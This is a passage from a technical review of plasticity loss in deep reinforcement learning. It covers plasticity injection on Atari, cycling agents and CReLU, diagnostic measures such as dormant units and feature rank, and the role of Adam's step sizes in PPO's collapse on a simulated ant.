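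The number of trainable weights also stays the same, since the new head replaces an old one of equal size. The encoder keeps learning, and gradients reach it through all three heads. The gradients from the two new heads cancel at first, so the encoder's first gradient is the same as it would have been without them. When Nikishin and colleagues replaced the encoder as well, the agent had to relearn its features from scratch, and this version scored lowest overall of those they tried.

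### Four Atari games

To diagnose a plateau, the experimenter saves the agent, adds fresh weights to one copy, leaves another unchanged, trains both and compares their returns. If only the copy with fresh weights improves, the old weights were probably limiting the agent. Repeating the test from earlier and later checkpoints can show when this began.

Nikishin and colleagues tried this with Double DQN on 57 Atari games. They trained for 200 million frames with three random seeds, and added the fresh weights after 25, 50 or 100 million frames. Four games illustrate the range of results.

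| Game | Ordinary agent | Injected agent | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Stops improving | Final return doubles | Severe loss of plasticity |
| Space Invaders | Improves ever more slowly | Improves faster late in training | Gradual loss of plasticity |
| Assault | Stops at about 2,800 points | Stops at the same score | Exploration problem |
| Robotank | Keeps improving | No benefit | No problem |

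In Phoenix, the injected agents did better early on, which suggests that the original network had lost its plasticity by about 25 million frames. In Space Invaders, all three injection times gave similar results, so the loss probably did not affect return until about 100 million frames.

The Space Invaders result is odd if plasticity simply declines with training. The head injected at 25 million frames trained for another 175 million, much longer than the original head trained before it began to learn poorly, yet it performed as well as the head injected at 100 million. The first 25 million frames may do disproportionate damage, as the primacy bias would predict, or the enlarged network may help for some other reason.

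After the injection failed in Assault, Nikishin and colleagues looked at the game itself. In a recording of a high-scoring player, enemies appear only above the player's ship until the score reaches about 2,800, and then also come from the sides. An agent that has learned to ignore "shoot left" and "shoot right" must now start using both. Poor exploration is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it comes from the rules of the game. The injection showed only that a new head didn't help. Training an agent from saved states just beyond 2,800 points, with frequent sideways shots, would test the explanation directly.

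### Results across all 57 games

Nikishin and colleagues judged by eye from the learning curves that injection gave a consistent improvement in 12 games, a minor one in 18 and a negligible difference in 24. It reduced performance in the other three games, Assault, Robotank and, most clearly, Demon Attack. Montezuma's Revenge was among the 24, which fits the Memento result, though a plain Double DQN agent may see too few rewards in this game for any network to learn from.

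They also plotted each game's improvement using the best of the three injection times. This shows what a well-timed injection might achieve, but choosing the best result also selects for lucky runs. If injection did nothing and the scores had independent, normally distributed errors, the best of three would still beat the ordinary agent by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. With three seeds per condition, some of the smaller gains could come from this selection alone.

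The aggregate comparison avoids that problem, because most experiments used a single injection at 50 million frames. Injection improved the overall score by about 20% compared with other ways of restoring plasticity partway through training, such as resetting the last layers or doubling their width. It was the only method that differed significantly from the ordinary agent. Resets may have done badly because the replay buffer held only 4 million frames, or 8% of the frames the agent had seen before a reset at 50 million.

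The benefit of injection grew with the learning rate and the replay ratio, and shrank as the network got larger. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, reduced the benefit but did not eliminate it. Repeated injections gave no further benefit at the standard network size but did help smaller networks. This pattern suggests remedies for a network that is losing plasticity, such as making fewer or smaller updates or using a larger network from the start.

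Changes to the optimiser state do not explain the benefit. Resetting the optimiser's running averages for the last two layers had little effect, and injection worked about as well when the new head inherited the old head's averages. Large weights were not a sufficient explanation either. Weights grew much faster in some games than in others, reaching three times their initial size by 20 million frames in Enduro but not within 200 million in Robotank. But penalising large weights left the overall score mostly unchanged, and strong penalties made it much worse.

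### Injecting the actor and the critic separately

An actor-critic agent has two networks that could lose plasticity, and injection can test them one at a time. Ma, Li and colleagues did this with DrQ-v2, a later version of DrQ, in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023). DrQ-v2 normally trains on randomly altered camera images, a technique called data augmentation, and learns poorly on many tasks without it.

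Ma and colleagues trained agents without data augmentation for the first million steps, then switched it on and added fresh weights to either the actor or the critic. Adding them to the critic improved performance significantly. Ma and colleagues compared this with the result for the actor and concluded that the critic's loss of plasticity was the main bottleneck. In agents that had used augmentation from the start, adding fresh weights to either network made no difference on the Walker Run task, which suggests that both networks could still learn.

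Augmentation alone could not rescue an agent that had started without it, so the critic's fresh weights seem to have mattered too. Two other results also suggest that the critic was important. Augmentation greatly increased the share of active units in the critic, while the shares in the actor and encoder changed similarly with or without it. Augmentation also helped when the encoder was a frozen network already trained on ordinary photographs, so poor visual features were not the main problem.

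The actor may still have lost some plasticity. It learns from the critic's estimates, so adding fresh weights to the actor helps little while the critic is wrong. To find out, an experimenter could add fresh weights to the critic alone in one group and to both networks in another. If the second group did better, the actor had a problem of its own that the critic's failure had hidden.

Ma and colleagues then adjusted the replay ratio based on the share of active units in the critic. They began with one update for every two steps and switched to two updates per step once that share had settled. On Quadruped Run, this gave a return of 784 after 2 million steps, compared with 579 at the low ratio throughout and 417 at the high ratio throughout. The high ratio was thus harmful mainly early in training and useful later.

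### When injection makes no difference

If injection doesn't improve the agent, that doesn't prove the problem is exploration. The new head still depends on the old encoder, so if the encoder can no longer adapt, the agent may not improve even if the new head can learn. Injection also preserves any errors in the old head. If the old head's values have diverged into the millions, the new head has to learn an equally large correction, as Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge.

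A comparison by Han, Park and colleagues (*FIRE*, 2026) suggests that injection can miss a real loss of plasticity. They trained DQN on Asterix, BeamRider and Demon Attack, three Atari games in which earlier research had found severe plasticity loss. They used one update per step and five seeds, stopped halfway, and applied each remedy to the same checkpoint with the same replay buffer. Injection performed poorly, while a full reset roughly matched their method on two of the games. Their method replaces each weight matrix with the nearest one whose columns are at right angles and of equal length, which is meant to keep what the network has learned while making it easier to train.

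In these runs, injection renewed only the fully connected layers, while a full reset renewed the encoder too. The reset also had favourable conditions, because the buffer held a million steps and the run lasted 2.5 million, so about 80% of the agent's experience was still available at the halfway point. The success of a full reset on Demon Attack suggests that the network may have had a plasticity problem that a new head could not fix, although the harm from injection in the 2023 study might have suggested that it had none.

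Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stagnant Neuron* that injection may also add units that are inactive from the start and receive no gradient, because it draws their weights without regard to the state of the surrounding network. They studied teams of agents that moved between tasks, and looked for units whose gradients were small relative to their weights. Their method replaces each such unit with the frozen original, a trainable new unit, and a frozen copy of the new unit that cancels its output. They give the new unit a positive bias to make it more likely to be active.

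This version achieved higher win rates than ordinary injection in several combat games, but it is less suitable for diagnosis because it leaves behaviour unchanged only at the moment of replacement. The published algorithm multiplies the frozen weights by 0.995 at every training step, which halves them in about 138 steps. The agent therefore soon loses the old unit's contribution, whether or not the new one has learned to replace it.

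Unstable learning is another possible reason for a null result. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) trained agents in environments where conditions such as a simulated robot's mass changed gradually. Injecting fresh weights into the last layer after 25%, 50% or 75% of training had little effect. It was also ineffective with TD3, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, and they warn that injecting fresh weights into a critic can harm learning. Methods that protected existing weights worked better, so they concluded that the agents lacked stability more than plasticity.

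That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because Chua and colleagues did not measure plasticity directly. It is also unclear which intervention they used, since their appendix gives the injection formula but a figure caption describes randomly re-initialising the last layer, which would be a reset. Still, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) found a similar problem in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, where they added noise to the observations and actions of SAC agents on otherwise fixed tasks. In the hardest settings, unstable learning from bootstrapped targets was a bigger problem than gradual plasticity loss. A fresh head that learns from the same unstable targets could fail in the same way.

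### When injection helps

A successful injection is more informative, but it also has several possible explanations. Plasticity has a broad definition and is hard to measure, so Nikishin and colleagues call restored plasticity their "best interpretation" of the gains. They consider it the most likely explanation because the design holds so much constant.

Injection triples the number of weights in the head. Two-thirds of them cannot learn, but they still add to what the network can represent. An agent with a larger network from the start reached a similar final score, though it took about 20 more hours of computing. The original head may therefore have been too small for the later stages of the game, even if its weights had not deteriorated. Doubling the width of the last two layers midway through training did not help, which suggests that size alone does not explain the improvement, but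 that change also disturbed the agent's predictions.

Fresh weights might also reduce interference. If training gradually aligns the gradients for different states, as Tang and colleagues argue, each update to a new random head would at first disturb fewer of its other predictions. The agent could then improve because it forgets less, even if its old head could still fit new data.

Injection keeps behaviour the same only until the next update. Policy churn soon makes the two copies act differently and collect different data, so the injected agent could by chance discover something the other never sees. Training both copies offline on the same data, with fixed target values, would remove this difference. If the injected copy's errors still fell faster, different experience could not be the reason.

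Even then, exploration might have caused the original damage. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the size of the policy's random variation significantly affected how much plasticity the network lost in PPO agents with continuous actions. An injection could therefore succeed in an agent whose exploration settings had made its network stop learning, but the new head might eventually fail too if those settings stayed the same.

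## Agents that cycle through games: measuring lost ability to learn

When an agent returns to a game, its learning can be compared with its first visit, which shows how fast it could once learn that game. This is a better reference than testing whether fresh weights help a stalled agent, because that test doesn't show how well the old weights should have been learning at that point. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found that agents often learned the same Atari games worse on each return.

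### Repeated visits to the same games

The main agent, Rainbow, played five games in a fixed order for 20 million frames each, then repeated the sequence, visiting each game up to ten times. It kept its weights and replay buffer when the game changed. Abbas and colleagues ran each experiment only five times because a single run could take more than a month.

Rainbow did fairly well on its first visits. On later visits to most games it learned more slowly and usually finished with a worse policy, and eventually it showed no improvement at all. The same happened in a cycle of ten games and with visits of 50 million frames, but the decline was milder with visits of 10 million frames. DQN also got worse when it cycled through ten games.

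Rainbow had mixed results when it cycled through modes of a single game, a smaller change than switching games. It clearly lost learning ability only in Breakout, mostly in modes that let the player catch or steer the ball. In Freeway it learned faster on later visits, and in Space Invaders it did well in all modes but one.

### Forgetting a game and failing to relearn it

An agent can score low on a later visit to a game because it has forgotten the game or because it has lost some of its ability to learn. Forgetting lowers the score at the start of the visit, whereas a lost ability to learn slows the improvement that follows. Suppose an agent climbs from 0 to 2,000 points on its first visit and from 0 to 800 on its fifth. Forgetting explains why the fifth visit starts at 0, but it doesn't explain the smaller gain, because the agent also started from 0 on its first visit.

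An agent that forgot everything but could still learn like a new one would repeat the learning curve from its first visit to a game on every later visit. Abbas and colleagues used that curve as their baseline instead of training a reset agent, and Rainbow fell below it. Data left over from the previous game can't explain much of the gap, because the replay buffer held a million frames and frames from the new game replaced them within the first 5% of a visit. Exploration is harder to rule out. Rainbow explores by adding noise to its weights and learns how much noise to use, so it may explore less in a familiar game than a new agent would.

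Measurements inside the network suggest that Rainbow's main problem was a failure to fit the data it already had, rather than poor exploration. On the tenth visit to Alien, Rainbow's weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, although its training loss had grown. In an agent that played only Alien for the same number of frames, the figure was 75% and the loss had fallen. A large loss normally produces large gradients, but Rainbow's gradients had shrunk almost to zero.

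The gradients shrank because fewer than 1% of units in the layers just before the output still produced a non-zero value. Rainbow uses ReLU activations, which output zero for any negative input and then pass back no gradient. The convolutional layers stayed active, but their gradients had to pass through the mostly inactive layers near the output.

Abbas and colleagues then replaced each ReLU with a concatenated ReLU (CReLU), which outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). An input of −3 becomes the pair (0, 3), so one output is active unless the input is exactly zero. With CReLU, Rainbow maintained or improved its performance on later visits to all five games, whether the network had more weights than the original or fewer. When agents learned a single game from scratch, CReLU and ReLU performed about equally well, so the improvement did not come from CReLU being a better activation function in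 general. This is good evidence that inactive units were limiting Rainbow in the game sequence.

CReLU did not stop the forgetting. The agent still had to relearn each game on every visit, and in three of the five games it fell further and further behind an agent that played that game without interruption.

### PPO under three kinds of change

In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) tested PPO in a small gridworld, where the agent collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. Training had ten rounds. In one condition, they shuffled the observations differently in every round. In another, they replaced the old levels with 100 new ones each round, and in a third they added 100 new levels to the old ones.

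PPO got worse over the rounds when the observations were shuffled or the levels were replaced, compared with an agent given new weights each round. The decline with replaced levels is surprising because every set of levels came from the same distribution. When the set of levels grew, earlier learning helped PPO in training, but it did worse on unseen levels.

| Remedy in the gridworld | Shuffled observations | Replaced levels | Added levels |
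|---|---|---|---|
| Plasticity injection | Worse than no remedy | Worse than no remedy | Worse than no remedy |
| New weights in the last layer | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| CReLU | Failed | Worked | Worked |
| New weights for inactive units (ReDo) | Helped | Helped less than the other regularisers | Worse than no remedy |
| Layer normalisation | Worked in training, poor on unseen levels | Worked in training | Worked in training |
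| Keeping weights small or near their starting distribution | Helped | Helped | Helped |

The last row covers several methods. An L2 penalty discourages large weights, while regenerative regularisation penalises distance from the starting weights. "Shrink and perturb" scales all weights down slightly and adds a small random value to each, and its soft version does this after every gradient step. The soft version combined with layer normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer's units, worked best overall.

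Plasticity injection, CReLU and last-layer resets again failed to solve the problem fully in CoinRun, a ProcGen game. Juliani and Ash tried only two remedies in Montezuma's Revenge, soft shrink-and-perturb and regenerative regularisation, and both raised scores. The poor result for plasticity injection does not directly contradict its success with DQN, because Juliani and Ash replaced only the final layers of PPO's policy and value networks, whereas Nikishin and colleagues replaced the last two layers of a DQN.

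### What researchers measure inside the network

Each remedy targets a property that might explain why a network stops learning. The best known is the share of dormant units. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare a unit's average activation with the average for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|},$$

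where $h_i(x)$ is the output of unit i for input x and H is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. If four units have average activations of 3, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the layer's average is 1, and a threshold of 0.1 makes two of them dormant.

In DQN, the share of dormant units rose throughout training, even on a fixed dataset. The share fell when the targets were also fixed, so Sokar and colleagues identify changing targets as the main source of dormancy. Deleting dormant units did not affect performance, which suggests that they rarely became useful again. The proposed remedy, ReDo, gives dormant units new input weights and sets their output weights to zero, so resetting a completely inactive unit leaves the network's output unchanged. With ReDo, DQN no longer collapsed at high replay ratios.

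The weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, measures how large the weights have become. Klein and colleagues describe several ways large weights could impair learning, such as by saturating units or destabilising the gradients.

Feature rank measures how many independent directions the network uses to represent its inputs. The experimenter feeds in a sample of states, records the last hidden layer's outputs as the rows of a matrix, and computes the matrix's singular values, which show how strongly the features extend in each direction. If one direction dominates, very different states produce similar features, which makes it harder for the network to assign them different values.

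Suppose the singular values are 10, 3, 1 and 0.5. One common definition of rank counts how many are needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares, which is 110.25. The first two reach 109/110.25, or 98.9%, and the first three reach 99.8%, so the rank is 3. Other papers apply the 99% threshold to the sum of the values themselves. The first three reach 14/14.5, or 96.6%, so the rank is 4. A third definition, based on entropy, gives 2.4. Ranks from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

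Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature in every direction. Its largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, and its effective rank counts the directions with meaningful curvature.

A target-fitting probe tests learning ability more directly. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) paused training every 5,000 steps and copied the network. They trained the copy for 2,000 steps to predict arbitrary new targets on inputs from the agent's replay buffer, and repeated this with ten sets of targets. If later checkpoints fit the targets less well, the network has lost plasticity. The inputs and targets are fixed, so neither exploration nor bootstrapping can affect the result during the probe. However, arbitrary targets may be harder or easier to learn than those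 the agent needs.

The probe also gives evidence against parameter traps. In the example Lyle and colleagues show, later checkpoints learned more slowly and erratically, but the optimiser could still reach better weights, given more time. If the old weights had trapped the network in a bad local minimum, its loss should have fallen at first and then stopped at a high level.

### Why these measures can mislead

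Lyle and colleagues trained 128 DQN agents on simple tasks in which each state appears as an image and the reward depends on whether the agent's action matches the image's label. They compared the probe results with weight norm, weight rank, feature rank and the number of inactive units. Each measure correlated positively with plasticity in some tasks and negatively in others. Agents with larger weights tended to lose more plasticity when the images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but slightly less when the images came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

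They argue that a real cause should have a consistent effect. This is a strong argument against any one measure explaining every case, but a factor can matter in one network and make little difference in another. The collapse in the number of active units in Rainbow could therefore be a real cause of its lost plasticity, even if other networks lose plasticity while their units stay active.

Juliani and Ash found that in PPO, larger weights and more inactive units were both associated with worse performance, while the sizes of the gradients and weight changes had no significant linear relationship with it. When they considered all the measures together, the number of inactive units no longer helped predict training performance but did predict performance on unseen levels. They suggest that plasticity depends on how far the weights have moved from their starting distribution.

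The distance a network's weights move cannot fully explain its lost ability to learn. Lyle and colleagues compared a network trained by gradient descent with one that took random steps of the same size from the same starting weights. Sharpness grew much faster under gradient descent, and only that network developed interference between inputs, so the direction of the updates mattered as well as their size.

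Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues built simpler counterexamples in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023). They trained networks that differed only in their activation function on 1,280 digit images, repeatedly shuffling the labels. Networks with leaky ReLU, which lets a small signal through for negative inputs, lost plasticity even though their updates grew larger. With tanh, feature rank fell but the network still learned. When they added a penalty that kept feature rank high in a leaky-ReLU network, its error still rose from task to task.

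*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) reports that a network without any non-linear activations also remained able to learn, even though its weight norm rose steadily. Klein and colleagues point out that measuring dormancy misses saturated tanh units, because their activation is high.

These measures can also overlap. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) compared several of them on the same image-classification runs and found that a unit that never fires is always dormant, although a dormant unit may still fire. Agreement between measures of never-firing units and dormant units is therefore not independent evidence.

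Lewandowski and colleagues propose the loss of curvature directions as a more consistent explanation. Across four image-classification problems, the Hessian's rank at the start of a new task fell when networks lost plasticity and stayed fairly stable otherwise. The researchers had to approximate the Hessian, and they say they don't know why networks lose these directions.

Reduced exploration can produce the same signs. Grieco and colleagues showed mathematically that, under some assumptions, when a PPO policy for continuous actions reduces its random variation σ, the gradient norm grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the sharpness at least in proportion to 1/σ². The Hessian's rank also shrinks as σ approaches zero. To test this on a simulated robot arm, they restored σ to its initial value every 500 iterations, and the gradients and sharpness roughly followed the predicted pattern within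 each cycle. A change in curvature therefore does not show that the optimiser caused the problem.

### Spectral collapse and optimisation readiness

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, explain how missing curvature directions could slow learning. In a simplified, linearised network with squared error, gradient descent reduces each component of the error separately. After K steps at learning rate η, the fraction left of a component is

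$$(1-\eta\lambda)^K,$$

where λ is the eigenvalue for that direction. With η = 0.01 and K = 1,000, a component with λ = 1 almost disappears, but 61% of one with λ = 0.05 remains. If training on earlier tasks leaves most eigenvalues small, the network can learn a new task in the available time only if little of the error lies in the slow directions. Longer training would still help, which fits the slow progress in the probes of Lyle and colleagues.

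Networks with more curvature directions at the start of a task reached higher accuracy on a sequence of image-classification tasks. Prakash and colleagues then trained networks with both an L2 penalty and a reward for high feature rank, which preserved plasticity in three image-classification problems and a simulated ant task. The reward alone failed in all four, while the L2 penalty alone failed in only one, so the penalty may account for much of the benefit. The experiments support using curvature as a warning sign, but they don't show that losing curvature directions causes the loss of plasticity, because the penalty and the reward also change the weights and features directly.

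*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network can have high feature rank and still be unable to learn a particular task. In one version of its example, a network receives 100 inputs and has an effective feature rank of 98. The task requires outputs of 1 and −1 for the two inputs whose features are all zero, and 0 for the rest. No gradient reaches the weights, so the network never improves. A wide enough network with random weights would very probably remove most of the error in one step.

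They conclude that a predictor should take the new task into account. Their measure, optimisation readiness, multiplies the strength of the gradient by its reliability:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\|g\|^2}{L}\times\frac{\|g\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2},$$

where L is the current loss, g the gradient over all the data and $\hat g$ the gradient from a small batch. A strong gradient gives a low score if individual batches mostly point in different directions. For a smooth loss and a small enough learning rate, the measure gives a lower bound on the expected improvement from one step.

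Wang and colleagues tested it by saving many checkpoints and checking how often each measure correctly predicted which of two checkpoints would reduce its loss by the larger proportion in one step.

| Measure | Slowly changing regression | Digits with shuffled pixels | Clothing images with shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 0.987 | 0.906 | 0.971 |
| Feature rank (entropy definition) | 0.698 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
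| Hessian rank | 0.734 | 0.821 | 0.852 |
| Share of active units | 0.671 | 0.346 | 0.534 |

Ties count as errors, which penalises measures that can take the same value at many checkpoints, such as the share of active units. The clothing images were a harder test because the networks had trained only on digits. On these images, the squared gradient norm alone scored 0.965, so most of the advantage seems to come from using the new task's labels. All the tests used supervised learning and covered at most the next 100 steps. In reinforcement learning, the labels would be bootstrapped targets, and a network can be able to fit wrong targets.

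### From a sequence of games to one unchanging game

Repeating the same games in a fixed sequence controls for their difficulty, and the experimenter knows exactly when the task changed. The first visit to each game shows what the agent can achieve in the available time. Juliani and Ash also trained PPO for longer on a single round and saw no collapse, so extra training alone does not explain why PPO got worse over the rounds.

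It is less clear how far these results apply to an agent that declines in one unchanging game, because switching games changes the images, rules and scale of the rewards all at once, while an improving policy usually changes its own data more gradually. Still, a network can lose plasticity without a change of task. In two of the environments Lyle and colleagues used, the agent's actions did not affect which states came next, and the changing bootstrapped targets were the main source of non-stationarity. However, the timing of plasticity loss may not fit a late decline, because Bordne and Biedenkapp found that it was most pronounced early in training in their noisy control tasks.

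Lost plasticity also does not by itself explain why return falls. A network that can no longer learn should keep the policy it has, so its return should level off. In the game sequence, training on other games erases the old policy, and lost plasticity prevents the agent from rebuilding it. In a single game, something else, such as interference or a few bad updates, must damage the policy. Lost plasticity could then explain why the agent does not recover.

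Running the target-fitting probe on checkpoints from before and after the fall in return would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the later checkpoints fit new targets as well as the earlier ones, lost plasticity is an unlikely explanation. If that ability declined before return fell, the network may have been unable to repair damage it could have corrected earlier.

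## A simulated ant that stops walking: the role of the Adam optimiser

Lost plasticity alone should not lower a policy's return, so something else must cause the initial drop. For PPO on the simulated ant, one possible cause is Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into weight changes. Its usual settings allow steps several times larger than intended.

### The ant experiments

In *Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Dohare, Lan and Mahmood reported that PPO and similar algorithms get worse the longer they train, even when the task never changes. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reproduced the decline with a different implementation of PPO, but only in some of the simulated robot tasks tested.

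The *Nature* paper studied the problem in more detail on a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, whose eight joints the agent controls. The agent earns reward for moving forwards, plus 1 for every time step, and loses some for large actions and hard contacts. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the ant jumps too high. Researchers usually stop such runs after 3 million steps. PPO's return on the ant peaked at about that point, so a run of normal length would have ended before the collapse.

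In one version of the task, Dohare and colleagues changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor every 2 million steps, so the ant had to relearn how to walk. They drew each new coefficient of friction from a range of 0.02 to 2. In the other version, friction stayed at an intermediate value for 50 million steps. They compared four variants of PPO, each adding something to the one before.

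| Version of PPO | Changing friction (100 runs) | Constant friction (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Adam, decay rates 0.9 and 0.999 | Does well until the first change, then gets worse and worse | Collapses after about 3 million steps |
| Retuned Adam, both decay rates 0.99 | Does much better, but declines after the first two changes | Declines less severely |
| Retuned Adam and an L2 penalty on large weights | Largely keeps its performance | Declines much less, but settles for a mediocre policy |
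| Retuned Adam, a weaker L2 penalty and continual backpropagation | Shows little or no decline | Improves throughout |

The L2 penalty prevented the decline only at a strength of about 10⁻³. Weaker penalties still allowed a large decline, and stronger ones kept return low throughout. Even at the best strength, the weights became so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour. Standard PPO also got worse on two other simulated robots, Hopper and Walker, in runs of up to 100 million steps. The L2 penalty failed on one of them (Walker according to the text, Hopper according to a figure caption), but adding continual backpropagation prevented the decline on both.

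### Why Adam can take oversized steps

For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2.$$

It then changes the weight by

$$-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}, \qquad \hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t},$$

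where α is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Both averages start at zero, and dividing by $1-\beta^t$ corrects for this early in training. After several thousand updates the correction has almost no effect. If the gradient is steady, m equals g and √v equals the size of g, so Adam moves the weight by α per update.

Now suppose the gradient has been close to zero for so long that both averages are practically zero, and then takes a constant new value g. After n updates, $m = (1-\beta_1^n)g$ and $v = (1-\beta_2^n)g^2$. If we ignore ε, the size of the step relative to the learning rate is

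$$\frac{1-\beta_1^n}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^n}}.$$

The new gradient's size cancels out of the ratio m/√v, so even a small gradient produces an oversized step. With the standard decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the first step is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 times the learning rate. The ratio then grows, because m adjusts to the new gradient in a few dozen updates while v takes thousands.

| Updates since the gradient changed | Step with decay rates 0.9 and 0.999 | Step with both at 0.99 |
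|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2α | 0.10α |
| 12 | 6.6α | 0.34α |
| 100 | 3.2α | 0.80α |
| 320 | 1.9α | 0.98α |

With equal decay rates, the ratio simplifies to $\sqrt{1-\beta^n}$, which never exceeds 1. This upper limit holds for any sequence of gradients because, with equal rates, m averages the gradients and v averages their squares with the same weighting, and the square of an average cannot exceed the average of the squares.

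In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, an earlier version of the *Nature* work, PPO collected 4,096 steps per round and made ten passes over them in batches of 128, for a total of 320 updates. A burst of oversized updates could last for a whole round, all computed from the same 4,096 steps.

The derivation describes an extreme case, though, because with $\beta_2$ at 0.999, v takes about 4,600 updates of near-zero gradients, or more than 14 rounds, to fall to 1% of its earlier value. A larger ε also helps. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) notes that reinforcement learning code often sets ε to 10⁻⁵ instead of the usual 10⁻⁸. If the new gradient is 10⁻⁴, this cuts the first step from 3.2α to about 0.8α. Clipping large gradients before they reach Adam is less reliable, because even a clipped gradient can give a ratio of 3.2 after a long run of near-zero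 gradients.

To check whether large steps occurred on the ant, Dohare and colleagues recorded the largest total weight change in any one round of updates within each million environment steps. Standard Adam consistently produced much larger changes than retuned Adam. This fits the derivation but doesn't prove the largest steps caused the collapse, because retuning also raised $\beta_1$ from 0.9 to 0.99. Each step then averages roughly the last 100 gradients instead of the last ten, which could stabilise learning in other ways. Setting both decay rates to 0.9 would keep the bound on step size without the longer averaging.

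Retuning Adam doesn't always prevent collapse. In *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024), PPO reached an average score of 800 within 400,000 steps and became unstable after about 600,000. With both of Adam's decay rates set to 0.99, it reached 700 in under 100,000 steps but also collapsed quickly.

### How continual backpropagation works

Continual backpropagation replaces a few little-used units during training. After each ordinary gradient update, it does the following in every hidden layer:

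1. It adds one to each unit's age and updates the unit's utility, a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. It counts the units older than a maturity threshold and adds a small fraction of that number to a running total.
3. Once the total passes 1, it selects the mature unit with the lowest utility and subtracts 1 from the total.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights from the distribution used at the start of training, and sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero.

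Suppose one unit has an average output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. The absolute values of these weights sum to 0.4, so the unit's utility is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A second unit has an average output of 2, but the absolute values of its outgoing weights sum to only 0.01, so its utility is 0.02. The algorithm would replace the second unit first, even though it is more active, because it barely affects later layers. The new unit has no effect on the output until training changes its outgoing weights, so its utility starts at zero. The maturity threshold keeps it from being replaced before it has time to become useful.

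In the ant experiment, each hidden layer had 256 units, the replacement fraction was 10⁻⁴ and the maturity threshold was 10,000 updates. If every unit were mature, the algorithm would replace one per layer about every 39 updates. In the long run, about half the units would be below the threshold, so the interval would be closer to 78 updates. This is slow compared with a full reset, but over millions of updates the algorithm would replace tens of thousands of units per layer.

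The choice of which units to replace seems to matter. Dohare and colleagues also tried ReDo, which replaces units with low activation, with 15 combinations of settings. With retuned Adam and a weak L2 penalty, the best combination did much better than standard PPO, but it still declined over time and did worse than PPO with the L2 penalty alone. They describe this comparison as preliminary.

### How much of the collapse does step size explain?

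Standard and retuned PPO differ only in Adam's decay rates, so the gap between them must come from the optimiser, either directly or through the data the agent later collected. The decline that remains after retuning needs another explanation. The L2 penalty and continual backpropagation, which both act on the network's weights, removed most or all of it. The collapse therefore probably comes partly from oversized steps and partly from gradual damage to the network. Dohare and colleagues attribute it to both forgetting and lost plasticity.

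The *Nature* experiments can't show how large each part is, because every version except standard PPO used retuned Adam. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* combined continual backpropagation with Adam's standard decay rates, but on a task that changed during training. Testing the same combination under constant friction would be more informative. If the policy kept improving, renewing the network would be enough, and the large steps might be harmful mainly because they damage units. If it collapsed, limiting the steps would be necessary as well. The two parts may not be separate, though. Weights grew steadily under both standard and retuned Adam, so retuning may only have slowed the same damage. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) argues that Adam doesn't fully explain PPO's decline, because the network's internal features also deteriorate, and PPO's clipping then stops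 working as intended.

Dohare and colleagues did not control for exploration. Each version of PPO collected its own data, so a version with smaller steps may have done better because its policy kept producing useful experience. Adam could also change exploration directly, because in the earlier version of the work the size of the policy's random variation, σ, was a trainable parameter that an oversized step could change abruptly. Grieco and colleagues showed that a smaller σ also tends to produce larger gradients, which could cause further oversized steps.

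The published curves show the return from episodes, and the methods describe no separate evaluation with the noise off. Some of the fall could therefore come from a change in the noise level σ rather than a worse policy. An experimenter could rule this out by giving all four versions the same fixed schedule for σ and scoring each policy when it takes its average action, although the versions would still visit different states.

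Adam may harm a network even when exploration plays no part, though the evidence is indirect. Dohare and colleagues trained networks to recognise digits in 800 tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The networks' answers did not affect the data they received. With standard Adam, they still lost much of their ability to learn, and about 60% of their units stopped responding to any image. However, the tasks changed abruptly, so the result applies more directly to the ant with changing friction than to the one with constant friction.

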